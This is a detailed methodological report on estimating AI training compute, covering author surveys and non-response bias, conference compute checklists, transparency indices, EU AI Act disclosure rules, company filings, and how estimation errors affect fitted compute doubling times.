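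An analyst can estimate how respondents differ from nonrespondents by using information available for both groups. If operation counts exist for most papers, comparing the two groups' averages gives a direct estimate. AI Impacts made this kind of comparison with demographic details in 2023 and found that women took part at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. An analyst who finds such differences in a compute survey can give more weight to answers about the kinds of papers whose authors replied less often.

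### Ways to raise the response rate

Reminders are the best-supported way to raise response rates. When AI Impacts tried different invitations in 2022, initial response rates were 8 to 9%, and they rose to about 17% after several reminders. The organization says this was not a careful experiment, but the increase is large. Such an increase would still remove little bias on its own. If those who reply and those who don't differ by 0.5 OOM, raising the response rate from 8.5% to 17% reduces the error from 0.46 to 0.42 OOM.

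The evidence for payment is less clear. AI Impacts paid $50 per respondent in 2023, but it also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders, so nobody can tell how much the money helped. Payment would be affordable for a small survey. Paying $50 for each of the 77 papers in *Counting Carbon* would have cost $3,850. Payment would not help with employees whose confidentiality rules forbid them to share the figures.

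Asking soon after publication helps because the records and email addresses are more likely to still exist. Vines and colleagues received data for 29% of the papers from 2011, which were about two years old, but for only 11% of those published before 2000. They also cite a comparable study, from a slightly different research community, that obtained 59% of datasets from papers less than a year old. When the address worked, researchers were as likely to reply about an old paper as about a recent one. It is therefore worth emailing about old papers too, especially if the analyst spends a few minutes looking for a current address, as Vines and colleagues did.

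Writing to a co-author can help when the first author's address no longer works or the first author has left research. The co-author may also have kept the logs if the first author did not. This is less useful for company papers, where the co-authors usually share an employer and its disclosure policy.

A promise of confidentiality could encourage replies from people who worry about embarrassment or their employer. CSET promised to report answers anonymously and has not released its raw data, under the terms of its ethics review. Its response rate was still very low, but without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the promise helped. Confidentiality also limits how an analyst can use the answers. An analyst cannot publish a figure for a named model and keep it anonymous, but could include it in an average or use it to check the accuracy of inferred estimates.

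A range is a compromise between an exact figure and no answer. One of CSET's options covered 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours. An analyst who records the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, about 158,000, is wrong by a factor of 3.2 at most. That is close to the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" estimate, though uncertainty about chip speed would add to the error. CSET's top option was "more than 500,000", which would put GPT-3 in the same group as models many times larger, so a survey of frontier developers would need more ranges at the top.

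An analyst could also send authors an estimate and ask them to correct it. Correcting a number may be easier than filling in a blank form, but no study of compute seems to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from the study of tinnitus trials, in which 23% of the authors replied to an email about a specific discrepancy. General invitations seem to get fewer replies, judging by how few corrections Sevilla and colleagues received after they published their dataset. A busy author might also approve a plausible figure without checking it. An analyst could test this approach by sending an estimate to a random half of the authors and a blank questionnaire to the others, then comparing the number of replies and the answers.

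Appealing to a rule has not worked well when nobody enforces it. For *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) requested data from ten research teams that had published in journals that explicitly required data sharing. Four refused, and none of them changed their answer when reminded of the requirement.

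## Conference checklists, transparency audits and disclosure laws

Some organizations can penalize researchers or developers who don't disclose compute figures. A conference can refuse to review a paper until its authors answer, and a regulator can fine a developer that stays silent. These requests are harder to ignore than an analyst's email, but the answers often lack something an analyst needs or never become public.

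### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist on research practice. In item 8, authors state whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources to reproduce each experiment. They answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (for papers without experiments) and add a short justification. Under the guidelines, they should name the type of hardware, give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because some runs failed. The checklist goes in the same PDF as the paper, so reviewers can see the answers. Later readers can see them too if the authors keep the checklist in the public version.

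The guidelines cover most of the inputs for the hardware method and separate the reported experiments from the rest of the project. They omit number format, utilization and total FLOP.

Authors have to submit the checklist, but they can answer "No", and a "Yes" can come with little information. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) answers "Yes" and gives about 200 GPU-hours for the reported experiments and roughly 300 for the whole project. *TF-PRVR* (2026) also answers "Yes", but its justification mentions only that the paper covers the compute resources, "including the GPU/CPU environment".

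The "No" answers differ just as much. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) acknowledges that it does not yet give a detailed account of compute, running time or cost. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) answers "No" because its authors had not reconstructed the hardware and running times for some older experiments, but it reports about 145 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for the experiments they had rerun, along with the time each run took. An analyst would learn more from this "No" than from the justification in *TF-PRVR*, so counting "Yes" answers is a poor way to measure how many papers disclose their compute.

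To turn even a specific answer into a compute figure, an analyst needs to know the number format and utilization. The H100's peak speed in BF16 is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so 145 GPU-hours at 30% utilization would come to about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In ordinary FP32, the chip's peak is about 15 times lower. The 145 GPU-hours also cover several runs, so a figure for one model has to come from the individual running times.

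NeurIPS asks about the compute used for experiments, which need not involve training. *TF-PRVR* presents a training-free method for searching videos, so any GPU-hours its authors reported would have gone into running existing models. Anyone who copied GPU-hours from checklists straight into a database could record training compute for papers that involved no training.

*Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 appeal by Sevilla and colleagues, seeks more precise compute figures by changing what researchers expect of one another. It argues that papers should report compute in the same detail that rigorous papers already give their data and model design. It also calls on the developers of the training libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX to build in automatic measurement, which would save authors most of the work.

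The appeal credits NeurIPS with encouraging researchers to report compute, but notes that the conference generally did not enforce this strictly and typically required only hardware and training details. None of the 2021 award papers it counted gave an unambiguous compute figure, though that count is now five years old and covers only a few papers. But the NeurIPS checklist item still has no question about FLOP, so authors can follow its guidelines in full without giving the total the appeal called for.

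### Other conferences and the CVPR form

ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language processing conferences, has a checklist question about the number of parameters, the total computational budget (for example, in GPU-hours) and the computing infrastructure. The parameter count is a useful addition because operation counting requires it. ICLR, another large AI conference, encourages but does not require a reproducibility statement.

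CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, went further in 2026 and required a separate compute form with every submission. Submitters had to complete only the hardware description and a final verification section, which CVPR estimated would take about five minutes.

| Section of the form | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware specifications | Yes |
| 2 | Compute to train and evaluate the final model and the strongest baseline | No |
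| 3 | Total development compute, including failed attempts | No |
| 4 | Anonymized training logs | No |
| 5 | Verification and comments | Yes |

The optional sections would be valuable to an analyst because they separate the final model from the rest of the project, and the logs would show how heavily the researchers had used their GPUs. But authors could skip all of them. CVPR later clarified that authors could also submit the form with an explanation instead of data if they lacked time or had competitive, proprietary or institutional reasons not to share it. This "opt-out" at least distinguishes authors who cannot share from those who never saw the request, which an email survey usually cannot do.

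CVPR offered awards to encourage fuller answers. A paper could win recognition for efficiency, judged partly by the compute used for each improvement in performance, if its authors completed the first three sections and the verification. That gives authors a reason to answer, but also to report low compute figures. Logs would make those figures easier to check, but only one of the awards required them.

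The conference promised authors that reviewers would never see their answers and that it would publish only aggregated results. It also promised to permanently delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference in June 2026. These promises probably made authors more willing to answer, but they mean that nobody outside the conference can use the forms to fill in a missing figure for a particular model.

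The form reached far more researchers than any email survey of compute. CVPR 2026 received 16,092 submissions, according to *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's blog post. The post reports that the survey's main finding was a strong correlation between a paper's acceptance and a higher GPU count. The blogger suggests that researchers with more GPUs can run more experiments and are therefore more likely to find something that works. Well-equipped groups may also have more experienced researchers, which could also explain the correlation. CVPR announced the release of its full compute report on October 28.

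### Whether checklists raise reporting

The best evidence that checklists raise reporting comes from natural language processing, whose main conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzed 10,405 checklist responses and found evidence that authors reported more information about efficiency after the checklist was introduced. This before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the field, such as growing interest in the cost of large models.

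Reporting has continued to rise since then. Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers at three language processing conferences naming an identifiable GPU model grew from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs grew from about 15% to 49%. Their data begin in the year the checklist was introduced, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Among papers with enough information, the median combined peak speed of the GPUs also rose, from about 91 trillion to 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, so researchers may simply have found their hardware more worth mentioning.

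Most of this improvement concerns which chips researchers used, and much less is known about how long they ran them. Chen and colleagues audited 240 papers that reported their GPUs and found that 92 gave any indication of consumption. If those papers are typical, only about a fifth of all papers at these conferences both identify a GPU model and give such an indication. That share overstates how many papers are useful for estimating compute, because a number of runs counts as an indication but doesn't show how long each run took.

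Chen and colleagues also examined which papers omit their GPUs. After they accounted for year, conference and topic, the authors' type of institution added little to predictions of whether a paper reported its GPUs. That makes it less likely that company researchers at these conferences, for example, are much more secretive than academics. It cannot show whether the heaviest users of compute are more likely to omit their GPUs, because nobody knows how much compute went into the papers that omit them. The heaviest users matter a great deal to any total, since the top fifth of papers with usable GPU information accounted for 84 to 90% of the GPU capability reported each year from 2020 to 2023.

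### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Conference rules don't apply to a company that releases a model without submitting a paper. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, puts pressure on such companies by publishing scores for how much they disclose.

In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using only public information about each one's flagship model. The average score was 37% overall and 17% on the seven compute indicators (12 of 70 possible points across the ten developers). Meta and Stability AI earned four compute points each. OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Hugging Face earned one each, and Anthropic, Amazon, AI21 Labs and Inflection earned none.

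Before publishing, Bommasani and colleagues sent the developers their scores and invited objections. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores. The email survey by Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia had a response rate of only 15.4%, but the two requests were very different. Companies have staff to deal with public criticism, and the invitation covered 100 indicators, most of them unrelated to compute. The average compute score was still only 17% after the replies, so they produced little information about compute.

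For the 2024 edition, the index team asked developers to submit reports on their own models instead of searching public sources. Fourteen did, and on average they disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. The average score rose to 58. This is good evidence that companies will disclose some things when asked, but these averages cover every subject in the index and do not show how many companies revealed their training compute.

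The 2025 edition found that transparency had declined after the earlier improvement and that gaps in data and compute persisted, according to *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026). Under the 2025 rules, a developer earns the point for a final training run by disclosing the total compute to at least one significant figure and explaining how it measured or estimated the total. The total should cover all stages of training. Rounding to one significant figure changes a number by a factor of 1.5 at most, well within Epoch AI's "Confident" range.

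### An audit of 41 model releases

Islam and Zaman used 24 of the indicators from 2025 to audit 41 language model releases from 17 families, based on documents available by the end of August 2026. They applied the criteria only to pretraining, so developers did not have to account for later stages such as reinforcement learning. For 27 releases, the developer had published the model's weights (its trained parameters) but little of the material used to make it. For the other 14, which Islam and Zaman call open source or reproducible, the developer had also published substantial training code and data, or enough information for others to reproduce the model.

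| Information required | Open weights (27) | Open source or reproducible (14) | All (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run, with the method of measurement | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Elapsed training time and hardware-hours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Provider of the compute | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 | 37 |

Only two releases met the criterion for final-run compute. Some other developers had published partial figures, such as GPU-hours or a compute budget, without enough detail about the method or the stage of training. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported GPU-hours and a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Islam and Zaman gave this disclosure no credit because Meta had not explained how it measured or estimated the total.

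An analyst can still use that figure. Meta stated that it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches Meta's total and suggests how Meta calculated it. It is still sensible to require researchers to explain their method. The total published for the 2017 Transformer looked just as precise, but it assumed a chip speed close to the peak, and readers could see this only because the paper explained the calculation.

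The audit therefore makes training compute look harder to find than it is for these models. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, and 37 of the 41 releases state the amount of training data. An analyst can use those two numbers to roughly estimate the training operations for about 90% of the releases, although only 5% met the compute criterion. The usual cautions about repeated data and mixture-of-experts models apply.

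Developers sometimes disclose less about compute for a new release than for the previous one. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, earned the point for final-run compute, but its successor OLMo 3 did not. Across 24 comparisons between neighboring releases in the same family, Islam and Zaman counted six gains and ten losses on the compute indicators. A loss can occur without the developer withdrawing anything, if the new documentation omits a detail and does not state that the old description still applies. An analyst who has a good figure for one release therefore cannot count on getting one for the next.

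The sample favors well-documented models, because Islam and Zaman normally required an official technical report. It also leaves out models without public weights, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whose parameters outsiders cannot count. ChatGPT produced the first scores, and both researchers then checked every score. The second researcher could see the first's decisions, so the audit does not measure how often two people scoring independently would agree.

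### Chip disclosure on Hugging Face

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did a much larger count, but only of the make of chip, which is one input to the hardware method. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, they examined about 4,000 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Their program searched each model's description, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the training hardware, and found none for more than 40% of the models. NVIDIA was by far the most common match, with 1,581 of 3,876 models.

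The true share of developers who disclose their training chips is probably lower than this suggests. The program treated terms such as CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips, as strong evidence of NVIDIA training hardware, but developers also mention CUDA when they explain how to run a finished model. The search terms also include Qualcomm's Snapdragon, a line of chips found mainly in phones and rarely used to train large models. On the other hand, the program did not look for some less common training chips, such as Cerebras's.

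Ríos and colleagues compare their result with Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Some of those entries come from outside reports or inference, so developers themselves disclosed the hardware for an even smaller share. Neither count covers the number of chips or the training time. A developer who writes only "trained on NVIDIA GPUs" would count as disclosing hardware in the Hugging Face study, but an analyst could not calculate training compute from that.

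### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities.

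The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard form for this documentation, with fields for the training time, the amount of computation and the method used to measure or estimate it. The Commission's separate guidelines explain what to count and how accurate an estimate must be. Together, these documents answer most of the questions about definitions that an analyst would otherwise have to ask each team.

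The public does not see the compute figures that developers report under the Act. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not their training compute, and officials who receive the documentation must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some information about it, but not its training compute.

Outsiders may still learn a lower limit on the training compute of the largest models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. A listed model usually took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though the Commission can also add models for other reasons. The list does not show how far a model exceeds the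 threshold.

The Act exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duty, unless they pose systemic risk. The duty therefore falls mainly on developers of closed models, who voluntarily disclose the least. In the 2023 index, open developers averaged 53% on the indicators about data, labor, compute and other inputs to a model, compared with 9% for closed developers.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a company for failing to supply requested information. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. As of December 2026, regulators can demand compute figures for new models,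 but an analyst who wants to publish those figures still has to persuade the developer to disclose them.

### Stock-market filings

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish detailed accounts, which sometimes show their spending on compute. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

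Denain and Wu used these totals to estimate the share spent on final training runs, but only the totals came from the filings. For the final runs, they took FLOP estimates from Epoch AI's database and converted them into dollars, assuming a utilization rate and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They also had to decide which models the money had paid for, so they matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later.

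The filings left the compute cost of Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video-generation model, uncertain. Denain and Wu estimated the cost at between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. That median is about 40% of their estimate for all of MiniMax's final training runs. When they excluded all the Hailuo models, the share of spending on final runs fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

Company accounts can also omit part of the compute. Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside providers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owned and used for research. Denain and Wu think outside providers supplied most of Z.ai's compute, so the gap may be small. The gap could be very large at a company that owns its data centers.

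A spending total can at least set a rough upper limit on the training compute of any one model. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would buy between 47 and 94 million GPU-hours. With chips that peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s and Denain and Wu's pretraining utilization of 15 to 35%, that comes to between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained within that budget could not have used much more than the upper figure, but it could have used a thousandth as much without changing the accounts.

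Denain and Wu called such filings their best source of data on compute spending so far and hoped for more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

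## What authors' answers change in an estimated compute trend

An author's answer corrects one entry in a database, but forecasters mostly use the trend through hundreds of entries, so how useful the answer is to them depends on how far it moves that trend.

### How analysts fit a doubling time

Analysts take the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute. They then use linear regression to find the straight line that best fits these values against the models' publication dates:

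log₁₀(training compute) = starting level + slope × years since the start

The slope is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Doubling a number adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, so:

doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ slope

A slope of 0.6 OOM per year gives a doubling time of 0.50 years, or 6 months, which is about fourfold growth per year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. This is 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold per year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

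Small differences in the annual growth rate become large differences in a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the fivefold annual rate to 2030 and gets roughly 3,000 times more compute for the largest models. Over five years, fourfold annual growth would give about 1,000 times more, and sixfold growth about 7,800 times more.

### How the choice of models changes the result

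In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They selected 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months using 98 models released between 2010 and 2022.

Most of that difference comes from the period and models covered, since the two groups used the same estimation methods. For their 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Their 62 later models gave 4.5 months. The two periods combined gave 5.7 months, slower growth than in either period alone, because the later trend line starts about 20 times lower than the earlier one ends. Such a drop can happen when a sample begins to include more small models.

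Heim's 2021 series covered 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021, and he found a doubling time of 6.2 months for training compute. He had left out one or two models designed to use little compute. With those included, the doubling time was about 7 months.

Growth estimates from a single database can also vary widely, depending on the models and period chosen. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1-fold per year for all notable models since 2010, 5.3-fold for models among the ten largest at release, and 9.5-fold for notable language models since mid-2017. Epoch attributes the last figure to language models starting far below the largest AI systems and catching up around 2020.

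Other researchers have fitted compute trends to their own selections of models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) used 47 frontier models from Epoch's data, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) used 12 chosen as representative.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 |
| Heim | 45 systems, without efficient models | 2012–2021 | 6.2 |
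| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 notable models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 |
| *The economic alignment problem* | 47 frontier models | 2010–2024 | 5.3 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 12 frontier models | 2012–2026 | 6.6 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 |

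Comparing yearly medians is less reliable than fitting a line, because a median can jump when the mix of models changes, even if no developer has changed its plans. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the median training compute of notable models rises 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025, which implies doubling times of about 2 months and 28 months.

### The disputed figure for AlphaGo Zero

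Authors' answers can matter a great deal when a trend depends on a few models. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2017, used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A more recent table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet, a ratio of only about 1,400. OpenAI's operation count for AlexNet matches Epoch's, so their estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of roughly 220. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not explain this difference.

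The effect of correcting one model follows from the regression formula:

change in slope = correction in OOM × years from the average date ÷ sum of all models' squared distances from the average date

For 15 models spaced evenly over five years, lowering the last one's compute estimate by a factor of 220 reduces the slope of the trend by 0.16 OOM per year. That would lengthen a doubling time of 3.4 months to about 4.0 months. With 100 models spaced evenly over ten years, the same correction reduces the slope by only 0.014 OOM per year.

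A comparison of two models is even more sensitive to changes in their compute figures. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled, on the grounds that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That implies a doubling time of more than four years. By Epoch's figures, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months.

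OpenAI confirmed most of its figures with the systems' authors but did not specify which ones, so readers cannot tell whether anyone at DeepMind had confirmed the AlphaGo Zero figure. Epoch wrote in 2024 that most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into simulated games, so anyone who asks DeepMind for the figure should say whether to include that compute.

### Random errors in the estimates

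The first illustrative case concerns errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. They leave the slope correct on average but make it less precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly the amount by which the slope would vary from one sample of models to another:

standard error ≈ total scatter ÷ (spread of dates × √number of models)

Here, scatter means the standard deviation of the models' distances from the line, and the spread is the standard deviation of their dates. Even with perfect compute figures, models would not lie exactly on the line, because some developers spend much more than others. Estimation errors add to this true scatter:

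total scatter² = true scatter² + estimation error²

Each of Epoch's three confidence labels corresponds to a 90% interval. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so dividing half the width of each interval by 1.645 gives the standard deviation of the estimation error. This is 0.29 orders of magnitude (OOM) for "Confident", 0.61 for "Likely" and 0.91 for "Speculative".

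If the true scatter is 1.0 OOM, the total scatter is 1.35 OOM when every estimate is "Speculative" and 1.04 OOM when every estimate is "Confident". Moving every model from "Speculative" to "Confident" therefore reduces the standard error by about 23%. An analyst could get the same reduction without changing the estimates by adding about 70% more models.

| True scatter (OOM) | Total, all "Speculative" | Total, all "Confident" | Reduction in standard error | Extra models with the same effect |
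|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 34% | 129% |
| 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 23% | 68% |
| 1.8 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 10% | 22% |

These values cover a realistic range. In Epoch's 2024 analysis, the typical prediction error was about 1.8 orders of magnitude for notable models and 0.7 for the largest ones, excluding two AlphaGo systems. Both numbers include estimation error, so the true scatter is somewhat smaller.

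In practice, the improvement would be smaller than in the table because many entries already have a better label. Moving every model from "Likely" to "Confident" reduces the standard error by only 11% when the true scatter is 1.0 OOM. Even a 23% reduction would change little for a large sample, narrowing Epoch's interval for notable models from 3.7–4.6-fold per year to about 3.8–4.5-fold.

### Errors that change over time

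Adding more models does not average out systematic errors. Epoch's regression assumes that its estimates are unbiased, and systematic errors violate that assumption.

A constant bias shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If analysts assumed 40% utilization for every model and the true figure was always 20%, every estimate would be twice the true value. The doubling time would still be right, but the line would cross any compute threshold one doubling time too early.

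A bias that changes over time alters the slope of the trend. Suppose analysts always assume 33% utilization while the true figure rises steadily on a logarithmic scale from 20% to 40% over ten years. Their early estimates would be too high and their later ones too low. If the true slope were 0.60 orders of magnitude per year, they would estimate 0.57, and a doubling time of 6.3 months instead of 6.0. If the same rise took only three years, they would estimate a slope of 0.50 over those years and a doubling time of 7.2 months.

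Nobody has enough data to rule out such a drift. When Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute by cause, it left out utilization, partly because the sample was small. Asking authors for measured utilization would help fill this gap.

Omitting reinforcement learning could produce a larger error. If its share of training compute rises from zero to half over two years and analysts leave it out, they underestimate growth by about 0.15 OOM per year in that period. They would estimate a true slope of 0.7 OOM per year as 0.55, and a doubling time of 5.2 months as 6.6 months.

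### Selective silence

In the third case, every answer is accurate, but the developers whose compute grows fastest are the least likely to reply. An analyst who fits a trend to the replies alone will then underestimate growth.

Suppose the response rate is 15.4%, as in *Counting Carbon*, and the nonrespondents' lead over the respondents grows by 0.1 OOM per year. The bias in the slope is the annual change in the bias of the average:

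bias in slope = −(1 − response rate) × annual growth in the nonrespondents' lead

This gives a slope error of −0.846 × 0.1, or about −0.085 OOM per year. A true slope of 0.6 OOM per year would be estimated as about 0.515, and the doubling time as 7 months instead of 6. After ten years, the fitted line is a further 0.85 OOM below the true average, a factor of seven.

If nonrespondents' lead in compute stays the same size, it changes the estimated slope much less than a changing lead would, even if the response rate changes. For example, if nonrespondents are always 0.5 OOM ahead and the response rate falls from 30% to 10% over ten years, the slope drops by only about 0.01 OOM per year.

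Such an error could affect forecasts of capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, as proportional to the growth rate of compute. It bases its compute series on OpenAI's spending, so a low survey response would not affect its results. But someone who built a similar model with a compute slope of 0.515 instead of 0.6 would overestimate the effect of compute growth by about 17%.

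Keeping inferred estimates for developers who don't reply avoids much of this bias, because only models with no estimate are then missing. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 have known training compute. If 37% of models are missing instead of 84.6%, the same growing lead would reduce a slope of 0.6 to about 0.563, which corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months. Neither count includes models that developers never announced.

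In the dataset compiled by Sevilla and colleagues, the training compute of large-scale models from late 2015 onward doubled every 9.9 months, far more slowly than that of the other models. They listed undisclosed models, chip shortages, engineering difficulties and limited budgets as possible reasons for this apparent slowdown, but warned that it might be noise in a sample of 16 models.

### Combining answers with inferred values

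Analysts can use the answers to improve estimates for models whose developers don't reply. For each model with a reliable answer, they estimate compute as if nobody had replied, then compare that estimate with the answer. The average difference, in orders of magnitude, measures the bias of their method, and the spread of the differences measures its random error.

Patterson's group published six utilization measurements. Their geometric mean, the suitable average for multiplicative factors, is 34%, close to the 33% that OpenAI usually assumed in 2018. The measurements vary around that mean by about 0.15 orders of magnitude, so six are too few to determine whether 33% or 40% is the better assumption. With the same spread, an analyst would need about 47 measurements to know the average to within 10%.

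About 50 measurements spread evenly over ten years would also be enough to detect a gradual drift, such as the 0.03 OOM per year in the earlier example, because the standard error would be about 0.007 OOM per year. The standard error of a compute trend fitted to 100 models over the same period, with a scatter of 1.0 OOM, is larger, at about 0.035. A modest number of answers can therefore help more with detecting a systematic error than with making the trend more precise. This works only if the respondents' utilization resembles everyone else's, so analysts should compare developers of the same type and chips of the same generation.

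They also need to know which kind of utilization an author measured. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to its database fields, distinguishes utilization that counts only operations contributing to the model from utilization that counts all operations the chips performed. The database has 63 values of the first kind and 25 of the second. Recomputation to save memory raises only the second, so mixing the two could create a false trend as recomputation becomes more or less common.

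After calibration, the analyst can use the authors' answers where they exist and corrected estimates elsewhere. More precise figures should get more weight in the regression, but the weights should include true scatter:

weight = 1 ÷ (true scatter² + estimation error²)

If models' true compute scatters around the trend by 1.0 order of magnitude, a "Confident" figure gets about 1.7 times the weight of a "Speculative" one. An analyst who ignored this scatter would give the "Confident" figure nearly ten times the weight. The trend would then depend mostly on the best-documented models, and secretive developers' models would hardly affect it.

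A second kind of weighting can correct for uneven response rates when the analyst uses only the replies. If 20% of university authors and 10% of company authors answer, each university answer stands for five papers and each company answer for ten. The correction fails if the companies that reply differ from those that don't.

When a model has no compute estimate, the analyst can impute one, meaning fill it in from similar models by the same type of developer in the same year. The analyst can draw many plausible values, fit a trend to each completed dataset, and include the variation between those trends in the final uncertainty. This is better than taking each missing value from the fitted line, which would add no information and would make the trend look more precise than it is. To test how much the result depends on assuming that models from developers who didn't reply resemble the others,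 the analyst can repeat the process with those models set 0.5 OOM higher, or with a gap that grows each year.

The analyst should label both imputed values and authors' answers. Epoch's database already has columns for the estimation method and notes. The labels let anyone refit the trend without the imputed values, or check whether authors' answers and inferred values give different slopes.

### Which models to ask about first

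Under the regression formula, an author's answer can change the slope most when the model's compute estimate is uncertain and its date is near the beginning or end of the period. A correction near the average date barely changes the slope. Corrections also matter more in small samples. In the example with 100 models over ten years, correcting the last one by a factor of 31 changes the slope by less than 0.01 OOM per year. With 15 models over five years, the same correction changes it by 0.10, enough to shorten a doubling time of 6 months to about 5.

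Anyone forecasting the frontier should ask about record-setting models first, because each answer could noticeably change the trend. Sevilla and colleagues had only seven such models from 2016 to 2022, and their estimated doubling time of 8.5 months had a 95% interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months. The list of candidates is short, since Epoch's database marks only 138 models as among the five largest at release. Many come from companies that rarely disclose compute, so an analyst should expect few answers.

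Analysts should next ask about models that have no estimate, starting with recent ones that may be large. Each answer adds a missing data point and may show whether the models that analysts could not estimate are unusually large. That would be more useful than slightly improving the figure for a model with a reliable operation count.

Neither group can show what typical nonrespondents are like. To find out, an analyst should choose a random subsample of the people who did not answer the first email and try harder to reach them by looking for new addresses, writing to co-authors and sending reminders. With 423 nonrespondents, as in *Counting Carbon*, the analyst might choose 50. If nearly all 50 eventually answered, the analyst could use their average for all 423 when calculating the full sample's average.

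With a scatter of 1.0 OOM, 50 answers would usually be enough to estimate the silent authors' average to within a factor of two. They would not be enough to reliably detect a lead that grows by 0.1 OOM per year. Detecting that would require a larger subsample or a comparison with operation counts for the same models. If only half of the 50 authors answered, some of the original bias would remain.

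An analyst should avoid choosing which models to ask about based on how far they lie from the fitted line. Asking only about suspiciously low figures, for example, would correct underestimates but leave overestimates in place, which could bias the trend toward what the analyst expected.
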